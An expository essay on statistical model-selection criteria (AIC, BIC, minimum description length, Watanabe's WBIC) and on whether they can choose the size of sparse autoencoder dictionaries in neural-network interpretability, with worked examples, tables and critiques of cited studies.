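A two-part code wastes bits. Once the sender has stated that exactly 200 of the tosses were heads, the second part needs to distinguish only among sequences with 200 heads, but the code still reserves messages for all the others. *Renormalized Normalized Maximum Likelihood and Three-Part Code Criteria For Learning Gaussian Networks* (2018) describes this inefficiency for regression models. The designer of a two-part code also has to choose how to encode H, and different choices can favour different models.

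Refined MDL deals with both problems by building one code from the whole model, using the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution. For example, two coin tosses have four possible outcomes. For two heads, the best-fitting coin always lands heads and gives that outcome a probability of 1. Two tails also have a best-fitting probability of 1. For one head and one tail, the best-fitting coin is fair and gives each order a probability of ¼. These four probabilities add up to 2.5 rather than 1, so NML divides each by 2.5 to get 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and bases its code on these.

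The NML code always uses log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits more than a code for the best-fitting coin, which the sender could have known only in hindsight. This excess is the code's regret. No other code has a smaller worst-case regret, because it would give at least one of the four results a lower probability than NML does, and so use more bits on that result.

The logarithm of the sum is the model's complexity, and it replaces the penalty of ½ log₂ n per parameter. For 1,000 tosses the sum is about 40, so the complexity is 5.3 bits, compared with 5.0 from ½ log₂ n. Grünwald interprets the sum as roughly the number of distributions in the model that we could tell apart using the data, so with 1,000 tosses we can distinguish about 40 coins.

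For many models with k parameters, the complexity in large samples is approximately

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ.

I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish θ from nearby values. The first term is nearly the same as BIC's penalty and grows with n. The second term does not grow with n, and depends on the number of parameters, their range and the model's formula. Grünwald warns that the approximation is generally valid only when k is much smaller than n.

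The second term can decide the choice in small samples. Stevens' model, y = ax^b, and Fechner's, y = a ln(x + b), both relate the physical strength of a stimulus, such as a light, to how strong it seems to a person. Each has two parameters, plus some noise. Grünwald describes an experiment in which Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's model and fitted both models to each sample. Stevens' model fitted better in 67% of them, even though Fechner's had generated the data. AIC and BIC penalize the models equally because both have two parameters, so they would also have chosen Stevens' model in 67% of the samples. NML penalizes Stevens' model more because it can fit a wider variety of data.

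But NML does not work for every model. For example, a normal distribution with an unknown mean has infinite complexity, because the mean could be anywhere. Restricting the mean to a fixed range makes the complexity finite, and each doubling of the range then adds one bit. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) uses a more general remedy, a "luckiness function" that gives some parameter values more weight than others. The user has to choose this function, so refined MDL is still somewhat arbitrary, though less so than the two-part code.

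### Finding the true model or predicting well

A criterion is consistent if the probability that it selects the best model approaches 1 as the data grow. When the true distribution is among the candidates, the best model is normally the smallest one that contains it. BIC is consistent, but AIC is not. Adding one useless parameter raises 2 ln L by a random amount. About 16% of the time, however large n is, that amount exceeds AIC's penalty of 2, and AIC selects the larger model. BIC's penalty grows with n, so this error occurs 0.9% of the time with 1,000 observations and 0.02% of the time with a million.

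Hannan and Quinn proposed a penalty that grows more slowly than BIC's, c ln(ln n) per parameter, measured in ln L, for some constant c greater than 1. Ding and colleagues describe this as the smallest penalty that guarantees a strong form of consistency for autoregressive models, which predict each value in a series from the k values before it. In the example, n is 1000 and ln(ln n) is 1.93, so setting c to 1.01 selects the five-parameter model that both AIC and BIC reject, while setting it to 1.1 selects the three-parameter model.

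Predictive efficiency is a different goal. Ding and colleagues measure it by calculating how much each model's prediction error exceeds that of the true distribution, then dividing the best candidate's excess by the selected model's. A score of 1 means that no candidate would have predicted better. They generated 100 series of 500 values from each of three processes and used each criterion to choose an autoregressive model of order 15 or less for each series. The table gives the average order chosen, followed by the efficiency.

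| True process | AIC | Bridge criterion | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 3 | 4.0; 0.78 | 3.3; 0.93 | 3.0; 0.99 |
| No finite order | 9.3; 0.77 | 9.3; 0.76 | 5.4; 0.56 |
| Order 10 | 7.0; 0.71 | 6.6; 0.67 | 4.0; 0.55 |

With a true order of 3, BIC almost always finds it and predicts nearly as well as possible. AIC does better when no candidate is true, and also in the last row, where the true model is a candidate. With 500 values, the estimates of ten parameters are so noisy that a smaller, false model predicts better than the true one, and BIC chooses a model that is too small even for prediction. So having the true model among the candidates is a reason to use BIC only if there is also enough data to identify it.

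Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no criterion can be both consistent, as BIC is, and minimax-rate optimal for regression, as AIC is. The worst-case error of a minimax-rate optimal method shrinks as fast as any method's can as the data grow. Bayesian model averaging, which combines models instead of choosing one, is not minimax-rate optimal either.

A single doubtful coefficient gives an idea of why. Its size can be measured in standard errors, the typical chance error in estimating it. Keeping the coefficient adds an average of 1 squared standard error to the prediction error, and dropping it adds the square of its true value. BIC keeps it only if the estimate is larger than √(ln n) standard errors, which is 2.6 when n is 1,000. If the true value is 2 standard errors, BIC drops it about three times in four, which adds 4 squared standard errors instead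 of 1. A consistent criterion needs a threshold that rises with n, because a fixed threshold would always let some useless coefficients through. As the threshold rises, the criterion drops larger coefficients, and the worst-case added error grows without limit. AIC's threshold stays at 1.4 standard errors, so its worst-case added error stays bounded.

Yang's theorem covers any consistent selection method, not just fixed thresholds like this one. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) extends the result to mixture models, which combine several simpler distributions. For these models too, the worst-case error of a consistent criterion exceeds the best achievable by a factor that grows without bound.

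The theorem is about the worst case, a coefficient that shrinks as the sample grows so that it always stays just below the threshold. A coefficient of fixed size eventually passes any threshold that rises as slowly as BIC's, because its standard error shrinks as data accumulate. If the true process is fixed, one criterion can therefore be both consistent and efficient in large samples. The bridge criterion in the table, from *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015), is an example. Its penalty for the d-th parameter is n^(2/3)/d, so later parameters are penalized less than early ones, and it never selects a larger model than AIC does. In the simulations, it came close to the better of AIC and BIC each time. Among the three models in the worked example, it selects the same one as BIC.

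*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) uses the switch distribution, which predicts observations in sequence and allows the best model to change as more data arrive. Grünwald and Roos say it combines "almost the best" of AIC and BIC. The "almost" is needed because of Yang's theorem.

A statistician therefore has to know what the model is for before choosing a penalty. AIC estimates which fitted model will best predict new data from the same source. BIC estimates which model is most probably true, assuming one of them is, and MDL finds which one gives the shortest description of the data. Ding and colleagues give the example of medical researchers deciding which genes to study in costly experiments. BIC would protect them from pursuing genes whose effects may be due to chance. AIC might add several genes with weak effects, which could improve a forecast but would be a poor basis for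 an expensive study. In the worked example, a statistician could reasonably use ten parameters for a forecast but trust only three as real.

### Why a simpler model can predict better

Philosophers have long asked why anyone should prefer a simple curve through a set of points to a complicated one that fits more closely. *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (Forster and Sober, 1994) describes the traditional view that the data cannot settle what form the curve should take, so simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory must. Forster and Sober argue that Akaike's result gives the data a larger role. A more flexible family of curves fits more of the noise, and ln L − k corrects for this when estimating from the data how accurate each family's predictions will be. On this view, simplicity matters because it affects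 predictive accuracy, and we need not assume that nature is simple.

Forster and Sober apply the same reasoning to unified theories. Suppose, for example, that one theory explains two data sets with a single shared parameter, and that two separate theories use one parameter each. The separate theories score better on AIC only if together they raise ln L by more than 1.

Simplicity can help even when the truth is known to be complex. In Grünwald's example, a statistician fits polynomials to noisy data from an exponential curve. No polynomial is correct, but a low-degree one predicts better when the data are few, and MDL selects higher degrees as the sample grows. He concludes that preferring simple models is a good strategy for small samples, and that this preference does not imply simple models are more likely to be true. A simple model's success in prediction is therefore weak evidence that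 it describes how the data arose.

When two models fit about equally well, the larger one can still predict better. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives pairs of regression models whose difference in fit stays bounded however much data there is. In a large sample, BIC is then almost certain to select the smaller model, even though the larger one predicts new data better.

Forster and Sober's argument also depends on noise. A flexible curve predicts badly because it has fitted noise in one sample that will not recur in the next. If the observations are exact and come from a deterministic process, there is no noise to fit, so a preference for simplicity needs another justification.

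## Applying AIC and BIC to explanations of a network

To compute AIC or BIC for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), we need a number of parameters k, a likelihood L and, for BIC, a number of observations n. The obvious choices are to count weights for k and training tokens for n. The likelihood is harder, because an SAE does not assign probabilities to activations. The usual way to get one from a squared error is to assume that each coordinate of the error x − x̂ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance σ², so that a smaller squared error means a higher likelihood.

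No published study seems to have used AIC or BIC to choose the width of an SAE or the size of a circuit. The nearest examples address related problems. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses AIC to decide how many underlying abilities to include in a model of language models' performance, but does not look inside the language models. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, review open problems in statistics and report that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete or minimal. For circuits, they suggest a measure similar to R², the share of variance explained.

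### The price of one more latent

Suppose we have activations for a billion tokens and add one latent to an SAE for a layer with 768 neurons, the width of GPT-2 small. The latent has 768 encoder weights, 768 decoder weights and one offset, which makes 1,537 parameters.

1. AIC admits the latent if ln L rises by more than 1 per parameter, or 1,537 in total.
2. BIC requires a rise of ½ ln(10⁹) = 10.4 per parameter, or about 15,900 in total.
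3. Spread over a billion tokens, these thresholds are about 0.0000015 per token for AIC and 0.000016 for BIC. (The unit of ln L is the nat.)
4. If we estimate σ² from the data, a small relative fall in squared error raises ln L by 768/2 = 384 times that fall for each token. BIC therefore admits the latent if it lowers the squared error by about 4 parts in 100 million.

This is only an illustration, since it takes the likelihood and the parameter count at face value, but real SAEs easily exceed the threshold. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gao and colleagues, doubling the dictionary cut the error by about 16%. If the doubling is from 32,768 latents to 65,536, each new latent lowers the error by 5 parts in a million on average, over 100 times the threshold. If the same trend continued, adding latents would improve the BIC score up to a width of about 6 million, or about 55 million with ten billion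 tokens. The width with the best score would therefore depend mainly on how much text the researcher had run through the network.

*Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) describes this behaviour as a known deficiency of AIC and BIC in large samples, and replaces their penalties with n ln k, where k is the number of active terms in an equation. Doubling k then requires ln L to rise by 0.35 per observation, however many observations there are. Estimation error shrinks as data accumulate, so a penalty that stays constant per observation can't be a correction for it and needs some other justification.

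The main difficulty in applying AIC to explanations of a network is that its penalty corrects for optimism, whereas people want small explanations because somebody has to read and check them. With a billion tokens, the optimism is tiny, and a researcher can reduce it further by running the network on more text. If estimation error were the only objection to a large explanation, the best explanation of a network would be the network itself, since its weights are already known exactly.

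Data can still be scarce for particular components. A latent that fires on one token in a million fires only 1,000 times in a billion tokens. To pass BIC, it has to remove about 4% of a typical token's squared error each time it fires, which is a demanding requirement. Circuits raise a similar issue because researchers estimate the importance of each connection from a sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that these estimates vary with the prompts, and that a cut-off can turn small fluctuations in them into large differences between circuits. Researchers seldom report this uncertainty. The remedy is to use more prompts or report how much the circuit varies, since a smaller circuit is not necessarily more stable.

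### Error without noise

In an ordinary regression, some of the error is noise that no model could predict. An SAE's error is random only because the choice of text is random. For a given text, the network produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding. The error therefore consists of structure in the activations that the SAE does not capture and any mistakes the SAE introduces.

Some of that structure may be impossible to capture with any number of latents. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) argues that if a flat list of sparse features were the right form for an explanation, larger SAEs should find more of the true features until none were left. Instead, some error remains, and the latents form groups with related meanings. The paper recommends methods that look for hierarchies. AIC and BIC only rank the candidates they are given, so they can't reveal that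 all the candidates have the wrong form.

Without real noise, the variance σ² has no true value to estimate. If the researcher fixes σ², choosing the width by BIC is the same as minimising

average squared error + λ × D, with λ = σ² × 1,537 × ln n / n.

Choosing σ² therefore sets the penalty λ. A researcher who assumes a standard deviation ten times larger makes the penalty for each latent 100 times larger.

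Estimating σ² from the residuals does not solve the problem. In the toy layer with features for French, dogs and code, the dictionary with all three latents has no error on single-feature tokens. The estimated variance is then zero and the likelihood is infinite, so no finite penalty can offset it, and the same is true of any exact copy of a network.

A model of activations can include noise explicitly. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of factor analysers, which divides the space of activations into K regions. Each region has a centre, a few directions along which activations vary, and independent normal noise in every coordinate. The model therefore has a likelihood, from which one could compute AIC or BIC. Shafran and colleagues trained such models on 100 million activations each from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with roughly 1,000, 8,000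 and 32,000 regions. They gave every region ten directions, as a compromise between capturing variation and keeping training manageable. The noise term covers whatever those ten directions leave out, so its variance measures the remaining variation, not randomness in the network.

### A new code for every token

Both criteria also assume that k stays fixed as observations accumulate. For an SAE, each new token adds a code, which lists the active latents and their strengths. With 64 active latents per token, a billion tokens need 64 billion strengths, while a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 50 million weights.

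If these strengths are not counted as free parameters, because the encoder computes them from x, then the SAE is using x to reconstruct x, and its error is not a prediction error. With 1,536 latents, two for each neuron (one for its positive values and one for its negative values), an SAE could copy every activation exactly. Only a limit on L0 prevents this, and AIC and BIC do not include that limit.

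On the Gaussian noise that Gao and colleagues used for comparison, doubling the dictionary cuts the error by about 3%, even though the noise has no structure. The error falls because each token is encoded with the latents that happen to fit it best, and a larger dictionary offers more chances of a good match. Neither AIC nor BIC penalizes this choice of latents, so BIC would select a dictionary of about a million latents for the noise.

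AIC and BIC fit more naturally in sparse coding, an older relative of the SAE, where the dictionary is fixed and the question is how many entries to use for one input. *Universal Regularizers For Robust Sparse Coding and Modeling* (2010) notes that a penalty of 1 per active entry corresponds to AIC and a penalty of ½ ln M to BIC, where M is the number of coordinates. For 768 coordinates, the BIC penalty is 3.3 per entry. This would set L0, not the dictionary size. It is also too lenient for a large dictionary, because on pure noise the best of 32,768 unrelated latents would typically raise ln L by about 8 by chance, more than the penalty for including it.

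*Model-based Sparse Coding beyond Gaussian Independent Model* (Xing, Xie and Zhong, 2021) uses the whole data set to choose the number of active entries. The method starts with one per input and allows one more at a time until BIC gets worse, counting every input's coefficients as parameters. It assumes that inputs share combinations of active entries, so that the number of distinct combinations becomes negligible compared with n. That may be reasonable for the images and biological data studied in the paper, but it is much less plausible for language, where almost every token could activate a different set of 64 latents.

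### Singular models

Counting weights has another flaw. AIC and BIC assume that each setting of the parameters gives a different distribution, so that enough data would single out one setting. Statisticians call a model regular if it meets this condition and a related one on the Fisher information. Models that fail either condition, including neural networks, are called singular.

SAEs have the problem in several forms. In the toy layer, the activation (2, 0) could come from French at strength 2, or from French at 3 with dog and code at 1 each. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some dictionaries have this ambiguity even when the number of active latents is limited. For any continuous encoder, there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. So two SAEs with the same dictionary can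 describe the same activation differently. According to the paper, the ambiguity nearly disappears when reconstruction is good, data is plentiful, latents occur in varied combinations, and latents that occur together point in sufficiently different directions.

Singularity can reduce the penalty for a parameter. Suppose a model predicts y as abx plus noise, and the true product ab is 1. The data can determine the product but not a and b separately, since a = 2 and b = ½ fit as well as a = b = 1. If the data determined both, the well-fitting values would fill an area of about 1/n, and the penalty would be BIC's usual ln n for two parameters. Instead they fill a band about 1/√n wide along a curve, so the penalty is only ½ ln n, the same as BIC's penalty for one parameter.

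Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, handles the general case. For large n,

−ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ misfit of the best parameters + ρ ln n,

where the misfit is −ln L and ρ is the learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold. In a regular model ρ is k/2, which gives BIC. In a singular model it is smaller, provided that the prior gives some weight to the best parameters.

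Watanabe illustrates this with a regression from six inputs to six outputs through a bottleneck of H intermediate values. In the test, the true relationship needed three intermediate values.

| Intermediate values | Weights | Half the weights | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 15 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 16 |
| 6 | 72 | 36 | 17 |

Each unnecessary intermediate value adds 6 to the number that BIC multiplies by ln n. It adds only between 1 and 1.5 to the learning coefficient, because most of the extra weights can vary without affecting the prediction.

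The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, which is normally unknown, and Imai (2019) notes in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* that mathematicians have worked out the coefficient for only a few models. Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, can be computed without knowing the coefficient. The user samples parameter values with probability proportional to the prior times L^(1/ln n) and averages −ln L over the sample. Raising the likelihood to a small power spreads the sample out around the best values. A power of β raises the average misfit above the best by about ρ/β, so a power of 1/ln n gives the required ρ ln n. In 100 simulated data sets of 500 observations each, WBIC chose three intermediate values every time.

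BIC's excess penalty can change which model is selected. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) compares two causal graphs at a singular point, where they are almost equivalent. BIC favors the sparser graph, while WBIC scores the two almost equally. In an SAE, the excess is clearest for a latent that never fires. BIC would add the full penalty of 15,900 nats for it, although its decoder weights could take any values without changing the output. A Bayesian calculation would add very little. However, applying WBIC to a whole SAE would require sampling tens of millions of weights.

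Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) extend the result to minimum description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They prove that when the model family contains the true distribution, there is a two-part code whose excess length over the ideal code grows as ρ ln n. The code uses fewer bits for distributions that occupy a large volume of parameter space, because the sender can state their parameters less precisely. They tested the idea on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, the number of rounding levels at that point rose almost linearly with the estimated learning coefficient (R² = 0.98).

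Urdshals and colleagues still had to choose the tolerance. They picked 0.5 because the loss curves bend there, and they report that other values gave similar results. A rise in loss of 0.5 is substantial because it cuts the typical probability of the correct token by 39%. They also warn that the estimated coefficients depend on the settings of the sampling method and probably differ from the true ones. The experiment measures how compressible a network's weights are, not how short a readable explanation could be.

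Singular learning theory corrects the parameter count, but it does not make BIC more useful for choosing a width. The corrected penalty is smaller than BIC's and still grows only with ln n, so the penalty per token becomes negligible even sooner.

### Estimating the number of factors

The best argument for using statistical criteria is that they work in problems that look similar. For example, statisticians often explain many measured variables by a few hidden factors, and can estimate the number of factors from the data in several ways.

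One of the oldest methods for choosing the number of principal components is parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965. It finds the principal components of the data, then those of random data of the same size, and keeps each component that explains more variance than its random counterpart. Minka's *Automatic choice of dimensionality for PCA* instead treats principal component analysis as a probability model and approximates the marginal likelihood for each number of components. Minka's method is guaranteed to find the right number given enough data. Kazianka and Pilz (2009) corrected its formula in *A Corrected Criterion for Selecting the Optimum Number of Principal Components*. The probability model assumes normal data, with equal noise in every direction outside the space of the real components.

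Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, need much weaker assumptions. They study economic data with N series, such as the returns on N assets, over T periods. They show that the usual forms of AIC and BIC, which base the penalty on N or T alone, fail when both are large, because each new series adds coefficients and each new period adds factor values. An SAE's codes create the same difficulty. Bai and Ng instead use a penalty that depends on both N and T, which lets them consistently estimate the number of factors without assuming normal errors, even if the errors are weakly correlated.

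A gap in variance between factors and errors makes this possible. Bai and Ng assume that the number of factors stays fixed as the data grow and that every factor affects enough of the series to contribute non-trivially to their variance. As N increases, the variance along each true factor then grows without limit, while the variance along any direction in the errors stays bounded. Language model activations probably have no such gap. Many features are so rare that they contribute almost nothing to the total variance, and more text is likely to contain more of them. The fitted curves for SAE error also fall smoothly as dictionaries grow, with no break to show where the real features end. All these methods can find at most as many factors as there are coordinates, 768 in the example, but researchers use SAEs because they expect more features than that.

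The Indian buffet process has no such ceiling. It is a Bayesian prior for data in which each item can have several features and the total number of features is unknown. If each item has α features on average, the expected number of distinct features among n items under the prior is α(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n). With 64 features per token and a billion tokens, this is about 1,360, far fewer than the latents in most recent dictionaries. The data can shift the estimate, but the slow rate at which new features appear is an assumption of the prior.

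A result on artificial data shows why some such assumption is hard to avoid. *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022) trained a dictionary with twice as many entries as there were patterns generating the data. Half of the entries shrank to almost nothing and the rest matched the true patterns one to one, so the method recovered the right size. But when the method also had to learn how often entries are active, it kept duplicate entries and halved their activity. One common feature and two identical features that are each half as common explain the data equally well, so counting the features requires knowing something about how common they are.

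### Testing latents against knockoffs

A researcher who cannot estimate the total number of features may still be able to test which latents are relevant to a particular task. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with model-X knockoffs, a method for limiting false discoveries when testing many variables at once. The task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 labelled sentences through Pythia-70M, took an SAE with 32,768 latents from layer 3, and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activity. The test then had four steps:

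1. Generate a knockoff for each latent, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but contains no additional information about the labels.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from all 512 latents and all 512 knockoffs, with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.
3. Give each latent a score W, the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
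4. Select the latents with W above a threshold t.

A useless latent is as likely to do worse than its knockoff as to do better, so the number of latents with scores below −t is an estimate of the number of useless latents with scores above t. Enkhbayar set t to the lowest value at which this estimate, plus one, was no more than 10% of the number of latents selected. That value was 0.158, which selected 129 latents, about a quarter of those tested.

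If the method's assumptions hold, on average no more than 10% of the selected latents are false discoveries. This is an average over repeated experiments, so, contrary to what Enkhbayar suggests, it does not guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 are false. The bound also requires knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar acknowledges this approximation but elsewhere says the guarantee does not assume normality. The knockoffs are also generated randomly, and the study reports only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the selection would change in another run.

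Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations. The test cannot show this, because it limits false discoveries and not missed ones. With more sentences, weaker latents might pass. The selected latents' average score was 5.4 times the average size of the others' scores, but a large gap is unsurprising because the study selected them for their high scores. The test also measures only whether a latent helps predict a sentence's label, not whether the network uses that latent.

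## Choosing a feature dictionary by description length

AIC and BIC penalize the weights in a dictionary but not the list of active latents that an SAE produces for every token. A description length includes this list because an activation can't be rebuilt without it. If 65 latents are active on each token in a 768-neuron layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary adds 65 bits per token, because each active latent takes one more bit to name. But doubling also shrinks the error, which then takes fewer bits to describe. If the error is roughly normal and equally large in every neuron, the 16% cut that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-2's activations saves 384 × log₂(1/0.84) = 97 bits, and the 3% cut they found for Gaussian noise saves 384 × log₂(1/0.97) = 17 bits. Doubling the dictionary therefore shortens the description of the activations but not of the noise, for which BIC would have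 selected about a million latents.

### Dictionaries for image patches

The approach is older than SAEs. Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, used it to choose dictionaries for small patches of photographs, and they developed it further in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011). Researchers at the time mostly chose the size of a dictionary, and the number of entries active on each patch, by trial and error. Ramírez and Sapiro instead minimise the length of a message with three parts:

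L(error) + L(coefficients) + L(dictionary).

The coefficients specify which of the p dictionary entries are active on a patch, and how strongly. If γ entries are active, the message encodes their number (log₂ p bits), which ones they are (log₂ of the number of ways to choose γ entries from p), the sign of each coefficient (1 bit each) and the coefficients' sizes. In a typical run, identifying the active entries took more bits than encoding the sizes.

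Each number in the dictionary takes ½ log₂ n bits, the usual MDL code length for a parameter estimated from n samples. (The 2011 version adds bits for entries whose pixels are hard to predict from their neighbours.) For example, a photograph of 512 × 512 pixels contains 4,096 separate patches of 8 × 8 pixels. With n = 4,096, each number takes 6 bits and an entry of 64 numbers takes 384 bits, so an entry is worth including only if it shortens the encoding of the whole photograph by at least that much.

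The message also contains the complete error, so the receiver can reconstruct the photograph exactly. Whole-number precision is enough for this because the pixels of a digital image are whole numbers. Ramírez and Sapiro model the error as measurement noise plus a second part, with more large values, that accounts for the dictionary's own failures.

For a single patch, the method adds whichever entry shortens the message most and stops when no entry shortens it further. The criterion therefore sets the number of active entries separately for each patch. To choose the dictionary size, Ramírez and Sapiro either start with no entries and add one at a time, or start with a large dictionary and prune it. They tried three versions of this search on one photograph, which takes 8 bits per pixel uncompressed:

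| Search | Entries | Bits per pixel | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning a large dictionary | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 |
| Growing, with full retraining at each size | 34 | 5.19 | 800 |
| Growing, with brief retraining | 20 | 5.22 | 150 |

The longest description is less than 2% longer than the shortest, but its dictionary is about an eighth of the size. An estimate of how many patterns the photograph contains could therefore be 20 or 170, depending mainly on the search. The criterion ranks the 170-entry dictionary first, but the growing searches never reached it because they stopped at the first size where one more entry did not help. Pruning has the opposite weakness. On a large collection of photographs, it removed only six of its initial 256 entries.

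Ramírez and Sapiro call their method "parameter free", which is nearly true. The user doesn't have to choose a sparsity level or a dictionary size, but Ramírez and Sapiro set the precision of the coefficients by hand, after finding that finer steps brought no practical advantage on natural images.

### Total information and the bounce

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* brought the idea to interpretability. In a short note there, Bricken and colleagues say that nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, and nobody knew how large a dictionary had to be to contain every feature without splitting some of them. They suggest that defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations might solve both problems.

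To measure simplicity, the researchers write the activations as a product of two matrices, one holding the sparse codes and the other the dictionary. They sort the entries of each matrix into 100 bins by size. An entry in a bin that holds a share p of all the entries takes −log₂ p bits to encode, and the sum of these bits over all entries is the "total information". If 95% of the codes are zero, for example, each zero takes only 0.07 bits. A larger dictionary has more entries to encode, but it may allow sparser codes, which take fewer bits.

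They tested the measure on artificial data, made by generating sparse vectors from a known number of factors and projecting them at random into 32 dimensions. They ran dictionary learning on this data with many dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, and plotted each solution's error against its total information. The curve "bounced" where the dictionary size matched the true number of factors. Solutions of that size formed the Pareto frontier and matched the true factors most closely. This is likely because a dictionary that lacks a factor must approximate it with several others, while a dictionary with too many entries increases the total information without reducing the error much.

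Anthropic wrote that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find, and asked readers to treat the result on artificial data as preliminary. There is reason to doubt that the bounce would appear in real data. The artificial data had a definite number of factors, whereas the error of SAEs on language models falls smoothly as the SAEs grow. The measure also depends on the width of the bins, which the researchers set from the largest entry in any of their experiments, so one run with an extreme value would have changed the score of every other run.

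### The cost of naming latents

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) developed the approach for SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the active latents for each token, and the friend uses these to rebuild the activations to within a tolerance ε. Unlike Ramírez and Sapiro, they do not send the error. Among the SAEs that meet the tolerance, they choose the one with the shortest description, which they call the MDL-SAE.

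An additional condition, called independent additivity, requires the explanation of several latents together to be approximately the sum of their individual explanations. Without it, the criterion might select a complicated non-linear decoder that compresses very well but whose latents mean nothing on their own. An ordinary SAE meets the condition automatically because its decoder is linear.

A simple upper bound shows how the two measures of size trade off. If L0 latents are active out of D, and each value takes B bits, then

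description length per token ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D).

For a public SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2, L0 is 65 and D is 25,000. With 7 bits per value, the bound is 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 neurons directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

The SAE's apparent saving of about three-quarters of the message comes partly from lower fidelity. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, and raw activations also take fewer bits if the friend accepts an error of 7%. For normal data with equal variance in every direction, the minimum is ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.9 bits per neuron, or about 1,470 bits in total, and unequal variances would lower it further. However, the bound overstates the SAE's length because it includes bits for the order of the 65 latents, which carries no information. Naming them as a set takes 648 bits instead of 950, which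 reduces the total to about 1,100. At equal fidelity, the saving is therefore closer to a quarter than to three-quarters, and it could be smaller.

The paper also considers an extremely sparse dictionary with one latent for every possible activation, so that only one is active at a time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so D = 50,257¹²⁸ and log₂ D = 1,999. The paper's formula gives a description length of 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits, but the paper reports 13,993. In reply to a reader's question, the researchers explained that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7 instead of adding the two numbers. The corrected length still exceeds 1,405 bits, but by much less.

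### The cost of the dictionary itself

A dictionary with one latent per activation would need to cover only the activations that occur, not every possible one. Suppose a researcher stores the activations for a billion tokens and uses each one as a dictionary entry. A token's code is then the number of its entry (30 bits) plus a value (7 bits), for a total of 37 bits. By the bound, this lookup table is almost 40 times as concise as the GPT-2 SAE and has no error, but it explains nothing.

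Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary removes the advantage, because the dictionary has one entry for every token and each entry takes 5,376 bits (768 numbers at 7 bits each).

| Method | Code, bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 SAE, 25,000 latents | 1,405 | 0.13 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| Lookup table, a billion entries | 37 | 5,376 | 5,413 |

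The lookup table is slightly longer than the activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary's length because it stays the same however many tokens the sender transmits. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size, such as the one that adds 0.13 bits in the table, but not for one that grows with the data. The dictionary's length is also noticeable for the largest SAEs, since 16 million latents on the same layer would add 86 bits per token.

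### Choosing a width for handwritten digits

In practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues replace the bound with a more exact calculation, in five steps:

1. Set a tolerance, either for the reconstruction error or for the network's loss when it runs on the reconstructions.
2. Train a range of SAEs with different widths and sparsities that meet the tolerance.
3. Round the latents' values as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
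4. Calculate the entropy of each latent's rounded values, which is the average number of bits an ideal code would need for them, and add up the results.
5. Choose the SAE with the lowest total.

Such a code uses fewer bits to identify a latent that fires often than one that fires rarely, while the simple bound assigns the same number of bits to both.

They tried this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and trained the SAEs on the images rather than on a network's activations. All the SAEs they compared had a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding each active value to about 5 bits changed the error by only 0.0001.

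The description was shortest at an intermediate width, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower SAEs needed more active latents per image, so recording the latents' values took more bits. Their latents looked like small fragments of digits or like the dense patterns that principal component analysis finds. In wider SAEs, few latents were active but each took more bits to identify, and many of the latents looked like complete digits from the training set.

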